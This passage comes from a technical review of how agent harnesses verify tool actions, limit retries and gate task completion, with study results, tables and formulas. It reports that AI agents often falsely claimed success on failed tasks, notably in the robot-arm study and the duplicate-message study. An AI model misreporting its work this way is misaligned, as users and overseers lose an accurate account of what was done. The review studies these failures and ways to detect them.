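The model that read transcripts accepted no failed copies or deletions, but it also rejected 20 of the 33 finished copies and all 40 finished deletions. Counting only false successes would miss these errors. For four of the rejected copies and 35 of the rejected deletions, the study recorded NotDetermined, the verdict it enters when the model's answer is unreadable. Many of the rejections may therefore reflect unusable answers rather than judgements that the task had failed.

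A single reading was nearly perfect for copies but poor for deletions, where it accepted nine of the 16 failures as successes. The deadline method accepts any reading that meets the full condition in time, so a single reading can wrongly accept a failure only if it comes after the deadline or tests less than the full condition. The published counts don't show which of these happened in the deletion runs.

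New runs in which the harness used the deadline method as a completion gate provide better evidence for it. Of 112 copying runs, half of them with the delay, the gate accepted 109 as complete, some only after further attempts. The other three ended explicitly marked as unverified. Later readings contradicted none of the 109, although with this many runs the true rate of contradiction could still be as high as 3.4%. The later readings also tested the same condition as the gate, which compares sizes and not contents, so a damaged copy of the right size would pass both times.

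The gate's verdict also depends heavily on the choice of deadline. In the 56 gated copying runs without a deliberate fault, 29 first attempts missed the deadline. All 29 copies eventually arrived. Sixteen needed the agent to act again, but for the other 13 the harness only had to check again later. Those 13 had missed the deadline, as the first verdict said, but an agent that took this to mean "the copy failed" would have repeated or abandoned work that was about to finish.

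The checks add little spending and use little computing power. For the two Claude models, whose charges the researchers could see, the gate raised spending on the model by between 5% and 17%. A verifier watching 100 tasks at once used about a third of one processor core.

### When every action passes and the task still fails

A verifier can test one action, such as storing a row, or the whole task. An agent can fail the whole task and still claim success. In *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), two agents, Claude Code and Codex, controlled simulated robot arms in 30 tasks, such as standing dominoes in a row or fitting a graphics card. When Claude Code failed a task, it claimed success 82.1% of the time, and Codex did so 70.9% of the time.

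The researchers then wrote postconditions for two kinds of action, grasping an object and placing it. The verifiers, which used only the cameras and the robot's own sensors, agreed with human labels in 88.6% of 149 cases. Agreement was 97.3% for grasps but only 80.0% for placements.

Bai and colleagues ran 60 episodes without these checks, 60 in which the harness reported each failed action to the agent, and 60 in which the harness also retried the action automatically. The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages they published.

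| Check on each action | Task succeeded | Failed, agent claimed success | Failed, no such claim | Share of failures with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 14 | 2 | 87.5% |
| Report failures | 44 | 13 | 3 | 81.2% |
| Report and retry | 40 | 15 | 5 | 75.0% |

The number of false claims barely changed, although the share in the last column fell steadily. With automatic retries, there was one more false claim than with no check, and the share fell only because more episodes failed. Differences of one or two episodes in 60 may well be chance. Only two of the 32 corrections made during retries recovered a failed grasp.

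Bai and colleagues conclude that feedback on single actions can't replace a check on the whole task. The weak check on placements is a possible rival explanation, because a more accurate one might have helped more. But there are also good reasons to expect their conclusion to hold, and Hoare's rule for combining programs makes them clear. If $P\,\{Q_1\}\,R_1$ and $R_1\,\{Q_2\}\,R$ both hold, then running $Q_1$ and then $Q_2$ leads from $P$ to $R$:

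$$P\,\{Q_1;\,Q_2\}\,R$$

Checking each action is enough to check the whole task only if each action leaves the world in the state the next one needs, and the last leaves it in the state the user wanted. A robot can fail this condition by placing a domino correctly, passing the check, and then knocking the domino over with its next movement. An agent can also forget a step, and these checks won't catch that because they run only on actions the agent took.

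The invoice formula has another gap of this kind because it compares the row with the action the agent requested. If the agent misreads the invoice and asks the database to store 840 dollars instead of 480, the row will match the request and the verifier will pass it. A check on the task would compare the row with the invoice.

Agents often don't notice that a task has failed, even when they have the evidence. In a new conversation, Bai and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the task instruction and the last camera images that each agent had received before it claimed success. GPT-6 Astra recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, and it accepted more than 95% of the true claims.

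Codex itself ran on GPT-6 Astra, so the same model could recognise most of these failures when it looked at the images afresh. In one episode, Codex reported a finished chain of upright dominoes and mentioned in the same message that one had fallen. The judge pointed out that the fallen domino broke the chain. The judge also had a narrower task, since it only had to decide whether the images showed success, and it hadn't just spent many steps trying to achieve it.

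These rates apply to 23 of the 30 tasks. Bai and colleagues left out six tasks in which the final images show too little and the judge rejected many true claims, and one in which neither agent ever succeeded. In one of the six, the robot has to repeat a tune on a xylophone, and a picture taken afterwards doesn't show which notes it played. To check such a task, the verifier needs a record of what happened along the way, just as it needs a log of sent mail to count the welcome messages.

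## When should a failed call be tried again, and how often?

An agent should retry a failed call if the fault may be temporary and repeating the call would do no harm. Two or three retries, with a longer wait before each, usually give most of the benefit. If a retry could charge a customer or send a message twice, it helps to check first whether the original call worked. An idempotency key is safer because it also prevents duplicates when the original request is still on its way.

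### Retry budgets and waiting times

Engineers who run large online services limit retries because retries can bring down a service that is merely busy. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's book on keeping such services running, gives the example of a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. The server rejects 100, and the callers send those again a second later on top of the normal traffic. The server then rejects 200, then 300, and may eventually crash.

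Google's chapter *Handling Overload* describes two retry limits that Google uses together. Each request gets at most three attempts, and each client may retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. If a datacentre is rejecting most of its traffic, the first limit alone lets the number of requests grow to almost three times the original. With both limits, it grows to about 1.1 times the original.

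Other systems use only the percentage. Linkerd, which manages traffic between services, allows any number of retries per request as long as the total stays within budget, according to Gateway API's *GEP 3388*. Its default budget is 20% of the original requests plus ten retries a second. *Retry Budgets* (Oliver, 2016) gives similar defaults for Finagle, a software library for calls between services.

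Limiting retries to a percentage of calls suits a program that makes thousands of calls. An agent that makes ten calls in a run would get one retry or none under a 10% limit, so a fixed number of retries per call makes more sense for a single agent. A company that runs thousands of agents against one service also needs a limit shared across them.

Google also advises callers to use randomised exponential backoff. The wait grows by a constant factor after each failure, for example from one second to two and then four, which gives the service time to recover. Randomising the wait keeps callers that failed at the same moment from all retrying together.

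Retries multiply when several layers of software each make their own. Suppose a model calls a tool up to three times, the harness tries each of those calls up to three times, and a library inside the tool sends each request up to three times. The service can then receive

$$3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$$

requests, although the transcript shows only three calls. Google's own example has three layers with four attempts each, which makes 64. Its rule is that only the layer directly above the failure should retry. If that layer gives up, it returns an error that tells the layers above not to try again.

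### When another attempt stops being worthwhile

Every failed retry makes it more likely that the fault is persistent. Let $q$ be the share of faults that are persistent, and let $p$ be the chance that one retry clears a transient fault. A persistent fault always survives $k$ retries, while a transient fault survives them with probability $(1-p)^k$. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the fault is persistent after $k$ failed retries:

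$$P(\text{persistent} \mid k) = \frac{q}{q + (1-q)(1-p)^k}$$

The next retry can succeed only if the fault is transient, so its chance of success is

$$s_k = p\,\bigl(1 - P(\text{persistent} \mid k)\bigr)$$

If half of all faults are persistent and a retry clears a transient fault half the time, then $q = p = 0.5$, which gives the following numbers.

| Failed retries so far | Chance that the fault is persistent | Chance that the next retry works |
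|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 67% | 17% |
| 2 | 80% | 10% |
| 3 | 89% | 6% |

The agent should therefore retry as long as $s_k V > c$, where $V$ is the value of a successful call and $c$ is the cost of a retry. If $c$ is 8% of $V$, it should make a third retry but not a fourth. It only has to consider the next retry, because the chance of success falls with every failure, so a retry that isn't worthwhile now won't be worthwhile later. In this example, three retries rescue about 44% of failed calls, and unlimited retries would rescue 50%.

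The right number of retries depends heavily on $q$, which the error message can help to estimate. For a denied permission, $q$ is close to 1 and even the first retry is probably wasted. If only 10% of faults of some kind are persistent, then after three retries have failed, the next one still has a 26% chance of working.

The formula assumes that retries of a transient fault are independent and that each has the same chance $p$. Kaynar and colleagues built this assumption into their test environment, but real outages last for a while. If a service is down for a minute, three retries within five seconds will all fail, and the second and third add almost no information. The formula would then overestimate the chance of a persistent fault, and the agent would give up too early. Backoff therefore helps the agent as well as the service, because longer waits make the attempts more independent.

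### When a repeat could do the action twice

The stopping rule accounts for the resources a retry uses, but not for the harm done if the request takes effect twice. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) defines a retry after a timeout as justified when either the service guarantees that a repeat with the same key has no second effect, or the agent has proof that the first request ended without an effect and cannot take effect later.

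The table applies their scoring to the welcome message from the first section. The agent's call has timed out and the log of sent mail shows nothing, but that doesn't prove the message wasn't sent.

| Agent's next step | Messages if the request was lost | Messages if it is still on its way | Messages if it was sent and the log is behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
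| Retry with a new key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Report the outcome as unknown | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Report success | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only a retry with the original key produces exactly one message in all three cases. An unprotected retry may turn out well by luck, but RetryBench still counts it as unjustified.

When the payment company Stripe receives a key for the second time, its server returns the result of the first request instead of charging the card again. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that the server returns an error if the details of the two requests differ. Stripe can delete a key once it is 24 hours old, and the server then treats a repeat as a new request. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* therefore tells developers to retry with the same key for up to 24 hours after a network error, then stop and find out what happened to the original request.

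The key has to stay the same between attempts. Mansoor and colleagues calculate it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time window. That works if the harness stores and reuses the key. If the model makes a new call a few minutes later with a reworded message, the key changes and the service sends both messages.

### Checking before each retry

Many services don't accept keys, so Mansoor and colleagues combine them with a verifier. Their wrapper, a layer of software around the tool, works as follows:

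1. It sends the request with an idempotency key.
2. If the response is a clear success or a clear failure, it passes that on to the agent.
3. If the response is ambiguous, such as a timeout, it waits and runs the verifier.
4. If the postcondition holds, it returns success without retrying.
5. If the postcondition doesn't hold, it sends the request again with the same key.
6. If the verifier can't tell, it goes back to step 2, and it returns failure once it reaches the retry limit.

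This procedure has gaps. Step 2 accepts every reported success, so it misses cases where a service stores half an invoice and returns a success code. The wrapper also returns "failure" when the outcome is unknown. In the printed version, the loop ends after the last retry without reading the response. The experiment allowed one retry, so a successful retry would be reported as a failure, unless the code that Mansoor and colleagues ran differs from what they printed.

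They tested the wrapper on the customer and invoice tasks in a simulated environment, using Google's Gemini Flash-Lite and 25 runs per cell. At the high fault level, each call had a 35% chance of timing out, and the simulator also added delayed updates, partial results and conflicts. The p-value in the last column is the chance of a difference in duplicates at least this large if the wrapper had no effect.

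| Task and fault level | Success, baseline | Success, wrapper | Duplicates, baseline | Duplicates, wrapper | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% | 0.0502 |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% | 0.0622 |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% | 0.0005 |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% | 0.0040 |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% | 0.0157 |
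| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% | 0.0002 |

Duplicates fell sharply in every row. The paper's summary calls the reduction significant in all settings, but two of the six p-values are just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The difference in success was significant only for the customer task at the high fault level.

The success figures are also too high. The customer task requires exactly one welcome message, but the wrapper scored 100% at the high fault level even though five of the 25 runs produced duplicates. If the duplicates were welcome messages, only 80% of the runs met this requirement. The printed postcondition doesn't include the number of messages, which would explain the discrepancy.

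Mansoor and colleagues instructed the baseline agent to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys, which makes the wrapper look better than it would against an ordinary agent. Their comparison shows that the wrapper beats blind retrying, but not how much it would help an agent that is free to check before retrying. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the verifier from that of the keys.

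A smaller comparison on the customer task answers part of this. The baseline succeeded in about 58% of runs, a version that checked but never retried in about 80%, and the full wrapper in about 72%. The duplicate rates were 42%, 20% and 28%. Each success rate and its duplicate rate add up to 100%, which suggests that every run with a duplicate counted as a failure here, unlike in the main comparison.

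The result suggests that most of the benefit came from checking. It's only weak evidence that retries did harm, because the paper doesn't give the number of runs for this comparison. With 50 runs per version, the gap between 80% and 72% would be four runs. The version without retries still produced duplicates, so something other than the wrapper must have repeated the action. Perhaps the model called the tool again after the wrapper returned a failure, in which case the model and the wrapper were deciding separately whether to retry.

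### When the first request arrives late

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone can't always prevent duplicates. Suppose a request times out and the service doesn't accept idempotency keys. The request may be lost, or it may arrive later. Until it arrives, every check gives the same result in both cases. An agent that is certain to finish the task when the request is lost must eventually resend it. If the request is only delayed, but for long enough, the agent will also resend it and create a duplicate.

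Li then measured how often this happens, in 25,930 runs with six simulated services. The six strongest models, told to perform each action exactly once, handled the ordinary case almost perfectly. When a service had carried out the action but the reply was lost, they usually checked before retrying, so they repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs. Mansoor and colleagues did not allow their baseline to check, so it is a poor stand-in for a strong current agent.

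The same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs when the request was still on its way, and in 74% when the network delivered a single request twice. Duplicate delivery produces no error, so the agent has no reason to check.

An agent can also wait before it checks. Li tried this with four models, once with every late request arriving after 90 seconds and once with delays between 40 seconds and two hours.

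| Method | Exactly once, 90-second delay | Exactly once, varying delay | Average simulated time, varying delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wrapper | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Check before retrying, no added wait | 38% | 36% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Every service accepts keys | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
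| The same, with the harness attaching keys | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

The second row is a version of the wrapper from Mansoor and colleagues, and it did not help with late requests. Waiting works well if the longest possible delay is short and known, but Li notes that few services publish it.

Idempotency keys worked nearly as well as waiting when the delay was fixed and much better when it varied, and they took less time in both cases. Agents used them without being told to in 98% of runs. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a late request created a duplicate. Duplicates occurred when the agent sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, in one case by adding "-retry1". A harness that stores one key per action would prevent both mistakes.

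Checks can even give an agent false confidence. The strongest models duplicated 28–31% of the unprotected actions they could check, but only 13% of those they couldn't. When they couldn't check, they usually asked a simulated operator instead of relying on an empty log.

Hidden retries did the most obvious damage. When Li added software that silently repeated failed calls up to three times, as many libraries do by default, the share of runs in which every action was done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Users would rarely have heard about the duplicates, because agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs that had one.

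### How wording changes the decision

A model may not use a valid key even when it is given one. In one RetryBench experiment, Liu and colleagues gave models a timeout, the original key and a full explanation of how keys work. They then added one line that mentioned a second, useless key.

GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the correct key in all 40 decisions without the additional line. When the line labeled the second key "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the correct key in 10 decisions, used the wrong one in 11 and left the matter unresolved in 19. With the label "Alternative key string", it chose correctly in 39. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time.

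With a third label, which described the second key as unrelated and not a recommendation, Luna made no unsafe retries, but it retried correctly in only 22 decisions and left 18 unresolved. Those 18 are premature give-ups, because a safe retry was available and the prompt asked the model to finish if it safely could. A test that counted only duplicates would rate this label as highly as "Alternative key string".

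Liu and colleagues used four small tasks with one decision each and turned the models' reasoning off. The wording effect appeared in one of three models, so it may be rare in practice. The effect is still a reason to let the harness attach the key, since the model then can't make the wrong choice.

### Agents that know a source is useless and keep asking

A tool can also fail by returning irrelevant text. Asking again breaks nothing, but it wastes the agent's steps. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to eight actions to answer a question with a search tool. In some runs, the tool returned paragraphs that belonged to other questions. After each result, the researchers asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether the result was useful.

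The models labelled 97–100% of a failing tool's results useless, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on one question out of 284. When the harness made it answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 right.

Agents that were told their action budget stopped at a different point, but not for a different reason. The smaller models mostly answered on their last permitted action. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget from 8 actions to 16, these models answered on the sixteenth action instead and made about twice as many calls, but succeeded no more often. Most models followed a written stopping rule only partly or not at all.

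The researchers then made the harness enforce the rule. After the agent judged five consecutive results useless, its only remaining action was to answer. Average success across six failure patterns rose from 50% to 60% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and by about three to seven points for four open models. Claude Sonnet 5, which already based its decision to stop partly on the evidence, gained two points, which could be chance. For several models, a stated budget worked about as well as the enforced rule, or better, but only because the test didn't count additional calls against the agent.

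The limit of five suits this test, where tools that recovered did so after at most three failures. When Zhang and colleagues made tools recover later, the rule could stop the agent just before the tool recovered. As in the formula above, the best limit depends on how faults behave.

A harness that forces an answer is a bigger concern because it can replace a wasted search with a false claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered from memory, and it wasn't right on 170 of the 284 questions. It would be safer to close the failing tool and let the agent either use another source or report that the search returned nothing useful.

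### Do earlier failures spoil later attempts?

A failed attempt usually stays in the agent's context, the text that the model reads before each step. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, argues that this makes the next attempt worse. In his model, the first attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p_0$ and every later one with a lower probability $p_1$. The chance of success within $K$ attempts is

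$$p_0 + (1-p_0)\left[1-(1-p_1)^{K-1}\right]$$

Yang applies this to Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of a set of real software problems on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If all attempts had the same chance of success, it would have solved 98.6% within three. The formula gives 81.2% if later attempts succeed only 11.3% of the time. Yang concludes that clearing the context before each retry would let Verdent solve 21% more tasks.

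The data don't support that conclusion. Yang chose the one unknown number, $p_1$, to match one observed result, so the close fit was guaranteed. Task difficulty could also explain the drop, because the tasks that remain after a first failure are harder than average. Yang's own figures show how large this effect can be. Another coding agent, USEagent, started each attempt afresh, with no earlier failures in its context, and solved 33.2% of its tasks on the first attempt. If every task had the same 33.2% chance of being solved on each attempt, USEagent would be expected to solve 86.7% within five attempts, but it solved 49.5%.

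Old errors may still mislead a model, but testing this would require giving the same failed tasks to agents with and without the earlier attempt in context. Clearing everything also removes the record that the first request timed out, so the agent may send the welcome message again. The harness should at least keep a record of the actions already tried and their keys.

### Budgets for money and for other kinds of recovery

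A limit on retries doesn't limit spending, because each attempt can trigger a long chain of model calls. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran their budgets, across 21 software projects for building agents. Some of these overruns cost users thousands of dollars. Khan found the cases by searching public bug reports for overruns, so they show that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

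The harness can prevent overruns by estimating the cost of each call before sending it and refusing any call that would exceed the limit. Khan built a tool for this in Rust, but a four-line Python counter worked just as well for a single agent, with no overruns in 30 runs.

Agents that share a budget can overspend it, because two of them can read the same balance before either has deducted its spending. In a test of this problem, agents overspent in all 30 runs with an unprotected counter, but never when only one agent could use the counter at a time. A strict limit can also stop work too early. Khan's default estimate set aside four to six times the real cost of a call, so near the end of the budget a call could be refused even though the remaining money would have covered it.

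Other harnesses limit each kind of recovery separately, so they can still try another when one reaches its limit. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) describes a harness with separate budgets for retrying, making a new plan, substituting another tool and switching to another model, as well as for time and cost. The harness classifies the fault before choosing a remedy. It waits and retries after a timeout, corrects a malformed request, and searches again if information is outdated.

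They compared it with two simpler methods in a simulation of 100 tasks, giving all three the same number of recovery attempts.

| Recovery attempts allowed | Remedy matched to the fault | Retry only | New plan each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0% | 85.3% | 88.2% |
| 2 | 97.8% | 93.8% | 94.3% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 96.7% | 97.8% |
| 5 | 100.0% | 99.2% | 99.3% |

Choosing the right remedy helped most when the agent had only one attempt, and by the fifth attempt the methods were almost equal. But this simulation didn't use a language model. In a smaller test with a live model, all three methods completed every task, so that test can't show which is best.

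The simulation also favours retrying because it draws faults anew for each recovery attempt, so even outdated information can clear when the agent asks again. With real persistent faults, the figures in the retry-only column would level off well below 99%, and switching to another remedy would probably have a larger advantage.

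## Does a compulsory check before finishing prevent false claims of completion?

A compulsory check can prevent most false claims of completion if it tests real evidence and the harness rejects any run that fails it. In one experiment, such a check cut unsupported stops from 40 in 66 runs to none, but most of those runs then ended with the task unfinished. Some harnesses only remind the agent to review its work before it stops. These reminders help agents solve a few more tasks, but the main study of them didn't measure whether the agents' claims became more honest.

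### What happens when the agent tries to stop

A completion gate comes into play when the model writes a final answer instead of requesting another tool call. For the welcome message, it could work as follows:

1. The model writes that it has sent the message and requests no further tool.
2. The harness holds back this answer and starts the check.
3. The check reads the log of sent mail and looks for exactly one welcome message to the customer.
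4. If the check passes, the harness ends the run as complete.
5. If the check fails, the harness tells the agent what is missing and the run continues.
6. If the agent has used up its attempts, or the check can't read the log, the harness ends the run and marks it unverified.

Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*, describe a completion gate that fails closed, so weak evidence, a skipped check or an unclear result blocks completion. Of the 1,800 checks with a known outcome in their records, 1,791 passed. They have no comparable runs without the gate, so the records can't show whether it prevented any false claims.

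Some gates skip steps 3 to 6. The harness prompts the agent to look again, then accepts its next attempt to stop. An agent that ignores the prompt ends its run as it would have without the gate.

A gate that can refuse needs a limit, or an agent that can't fix the problem will never finish. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, calculate how much work such a limit allows when a task has several steps, each with its own gate. A failure late in the task may send work back to an earlier step, which then gets a fresh set of attempts. If step $v$ allows $m_v$ attempts and the whole task allows $R$ such repairs, the total number of attempts is at most

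$$(R+1)\sum_v m_v$$

Three steps with four attempts each and two repairs therefore allow up to 36 attempts. The limit $R$ has to apply to the whole task. If each step had its own repair limit, two steps could send work back to each other forever, because every repair would restore the other step's allowance.

### Gates that ask the agent to look again

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 ways of getting coding agents to check their work. They tested seven models on parts of two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench, where the agent works at a command line, and SWE-bench Verified, where it fixes real faults in open-source software. Automatic tests graded the results. Without added checking, the models solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks.

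The 17 designs fall into four levels, by when the checking happens and who does it. The table shows each level's range of average gains, in percentage points, and its cost as a multiple of the cost without the design.

| Level | Gain, Terminal-Bench | Gain, SWE-bench | Cost, Terminal-Bench | Cost, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0: instructions at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08 | 0.93–0.94 |
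| L1: reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12 | 0.85–0.89 |
| L2: completion gates | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76 for rejections | 1.48–1.56 for rejections |
| L3: review by a separate model | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25 | 1.00–1.04 |

All eight completion gates only send the agent a message. Each gate sends its message once, when the agent first tries to stop, and lets the agent stop on its next attempt. The early versions also send the message when 80% of the time has passed, if the agent is still working.

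| What the message tells the agent | Gain, Terminal-Bench | Gain, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Reread your changes | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Run what you changed (automated notice) | +2.6 | −0.5 |
| Run what you changed (system message) | +4.5 | +1.5 |
| Run what you changed (as if from the user) | +4.1 | −0.3 |
| The same, early version | +4.8 | +4.1 |
| The task is not complete (automated notice) | +4.0 | +5.3 |
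| The task is not complete (as if from the user) | +2.1 | +4.1 |
| The same, early version | +6.0 | +6.2 |

With the automated notice, running the work led to better scores than rereading it on Terminal-Bench but slightly worse scores on SWE-bench, although running would be expected to reveal more. These differences may be due to chance. Most models' published score changes are multiples of just over one point, which implies fewer than 90 runs per model on each benchmark. Even averaged over seven models, a gap of two or three points between two gates is weak evidence that one is better. Models also reacted very differently. The automated notice to run the work raised Qwen3.8-Max's score on Terminal-Bench by 12 points and lowered DeepSeek V4-Flash's by almost 11.

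The rejection message states that "an automated verification pass" has found the task incomplete, but the harness ran no such pass and sends the same message to agents whose work is already correct. Agents generally treat the message as true. After a rejection that seemed to come from the user, they typically took another 12 to 19 steps, compared with four to six after the request to reread, and they changed files in 86–96% of runs. This extra work explains the higher cost.

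More work can fix a result or damage it. In one task, the agent had to write a search pattern to find dates in lines of a log. After an early rejection, MiniMax-M2.5 noticed that its pattern missed dates that came before the network address, and corrected it. In another task, Kimi-K2.7-Code responded to an early request to recheck its work by publishing test content to a website. It failed the task because it left that content there.

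Zhang, Zhu and colleagues measured success and cost but not false claims. Even with the best gate, agents failed 39% of the Terminal-Bench runs, and the gate could not stop them from reporting success. The messages that ask the agent to run its work might still improve honesty, because the automated notice also tells it to write "unverified" if it can't run something. The study doesn't report how often agents wrote this.

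Having a separate model, called a critic, review the work did better and cost less. The critic receives the task and the agent's changes, runs its own tests and returns any faults it finds. In the log task, a critic tried a line with the date first and showed MiniMax-M2.5 the missed match, so the agent didn't have to guess what was wrong. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues recommend using a cheap critic rather than asking the agent to recheck its own work at the end. They found the same pattern in 18 visual tasks, such as building a playable game. Human raters compared each result with one made without checking. More raters preferred the checked version, by a margin of 13 to 24 percentage points with a critic but under three points with the one completion gate tested.

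The standard critic can reject the agent's work only once, since the harness accepts the next version without another review. Allowing up to four rounds raised success on Terminal-Bench from 62.7% to 66.1%, and the cost per run from $0.47 to $0.77. Most of the gain in success came with the second round. The agent may also fail to fix a fault that the critic correctly identifies. In one run, the critic found that a program didn't clean up after a user cancelled it, but the agent ran out of time before fixing this.

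### Gates that can refuse

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) measured how many wrong results a final check lets through on the retail and airline tasks of tau2-bench. After each run, the model that had served the customer read up to eight of the last messages, each cut to 300 characters, and could reject the run as incomplete. It could not access the database during this check.

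| Runs that the gate rejected | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 83 of 137 (61%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Correct runs | 16 of 92 (17%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |

In the shop, the gate cut the share of runs that wrongly passed as complete from 57.2% to 21.0%, for less than a cent per run. That is a large effect for such a weak check, but 48 failed runs still passed, about two in five of the runs it accepted.

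The study counted any run that ended normally as a claim of completion, even if the agent's last message admitted failure. Judging by Advani's results on the same benchmark, the 57.2% probably includes many runs in which the agent made no false claim, and some of the gate's 83 correct rejections may only have confirmed failures the agent had already admitted.

This gate also gave the agent no chance to repair its work, so it could not raise the success rate. It ran after the agent had finished, too late to reverse a wrong refund. It also rejected 16 correct runs, and each rejection would have sent someone to check a finished job.

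Deng (2026), in *Goal-Autopilot*, describes a stricter gate and proves when it can't let a false claim through. Before the run, a model divides the goal into steps and writes a test for each that a program can execute. The run may end as done only if every test has run and passed. Let $g_s$ be the condition that the test for step $s$ checks, and $G$ the goal. A run that ends as done has reached the goal if no test passes wrongly, the agent has no way around the tests, and the conditions together guarantee the goal:

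$$\Bigl(\bigwedge_{s} g_s\Bigr) \Rightarrow G$$

This last condition is the hardest to meet. The written postconditions for the invoice and the welcome message did not meet it because they left something out. In an early trial, a weak model received a goal that listed several kinds of dangerous file path to reject. The model wrote a test that checked for only one type of error, and the agent passed that test with a one-line check. Deng therefore added an audit that compares the plan with the goal before the agent starts.

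Deng then ran this system, Autopilot, 1,050 times on coding tasks. It made false claims in 0.95% of runs, compared with 25.05% for StateFlow, a similar system that doesn't enforce the tests. However, Autopilot stalled in 88% of its runs and completed only about 8% successfully, compared with 28% for StateFlow.

The gate itself accounts for little of the low rate of false claims. In 866 of the 928 stalled runs, the audit rejected the plan before the agent had done anything, so the agent had no chance to falsely claim it had finished. In the 750 runs on real software faults, Autopilot solved none of the faults but falsely reported success five times.

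### Tying each claim to evidence

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, tests a gate for agents that look up and calculate answers. In evidence-carrying termination, the agent may finish only if it can show which tool results support each part of its answer. Suppose a user asks for a shop's total sales in March. The gate uses three records:

- The contract $R$ lists the answers required, the shop and dates that the evidence must cover, and the calculations allowed. The agent doesn't write it.
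- The ledger $E$ holds a receipt for each tool result, with its source, what it covers and whether the call succeeded.
- The certificate $C$ is what the agent submits when it wants to stop. For each required answer, it gives the value, the receipts that support it and the calculation used.

An ordinary program compares the three:

$$V(C, E, R) \in \{\text{complete},\ \text{continue}\}$$

The program confirms that the certificate belongs to this task and this ledger, and that no required answer is missing. It then looks up every receipt the agent cited and rejects any that is for a failed call, for February or for another shop. It also repeats the calculation and compares the result with the agent's figure. If any check fails, the program returns a code for the reason and the run continues.

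Liu first tried the gate on 288 prepared cases with a fault, such as a missing answer or an altered value. It accepted none of these and all 36 cases without a fault. A critic taken from existing software accepted 252 of the faulty cases, as many as a method that relies on the agent's own completion signal. This comparison is weak because Liu chose faults that match the gate's rules, and the critic decided every case using shortcuts that don't need a model.

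The second experiment used 24 new tasks and let agents respond to the gate. In half of the runs, the agent started with all the evidence it needed. In the other half, something was missing or wrong, but the agent could still fix it. Liu ran every task from both starting points three times with each of four methods, for 576 runs. The agent could make up to four decisions and three more tool calls per run. The main results leave out two tasks that tested whether the ledger could be trusted.

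| Method | Unsupported stops, incomplete start (of 66) | Supported completions, both starts (of 132) | Needless continuation, finished start (of 66) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic alone | 47 | 84 | 0 |
| Critic with its controller | 40 | 92 | 0 |
| Model that reads the full record | 18 | 64 | 21 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 97 | 0 |

The controller is the software that normally surrounds the critic and lets a stuck agent try once to recover. The critic did slightly worse without it. The model that read the full record let some agents stop too early and kept others working after they had finished.

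The absence of unsupported stops follows almost directly from the design, because the gate only accepts answers that meet the standard of support the study is testing. The more informative result is that this strictness didn't reduce the number of supported completions. The increase of five could be due to chance.

Neither the gate nor the controller kept any agent working needlessly from a finished start, so 66 of each method's supported completions in the table presumably come from those runs. That leaves 31 from incomplete starts with the gate and 26 with the controller. The other 35 incomplete starts with the gate ended without a completed answer. The gate thus replaced the 40 unsupported stops with five more supported completions and 35 unfinished tasks. The agent could in principle have finished all 35, and a larger budget might have let it finish some of them.

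The gate used an average of 4,653 more tokens per run than the controller, and added about two seconds and a quarter of a cent. This overhead is small compared with an expensive wrong answer. But the experiment used one older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on artificial data. Someone also has to write a contract for every kind of task.

Also, a valid certificate shows only that the answer follows from the recorded evidence. An agent that correctly adds up half a table, as one did in RetryRealistic, could pass this gate unless the contract or the software that writes the receipts caught the missing rows.

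### How a gate itself fails

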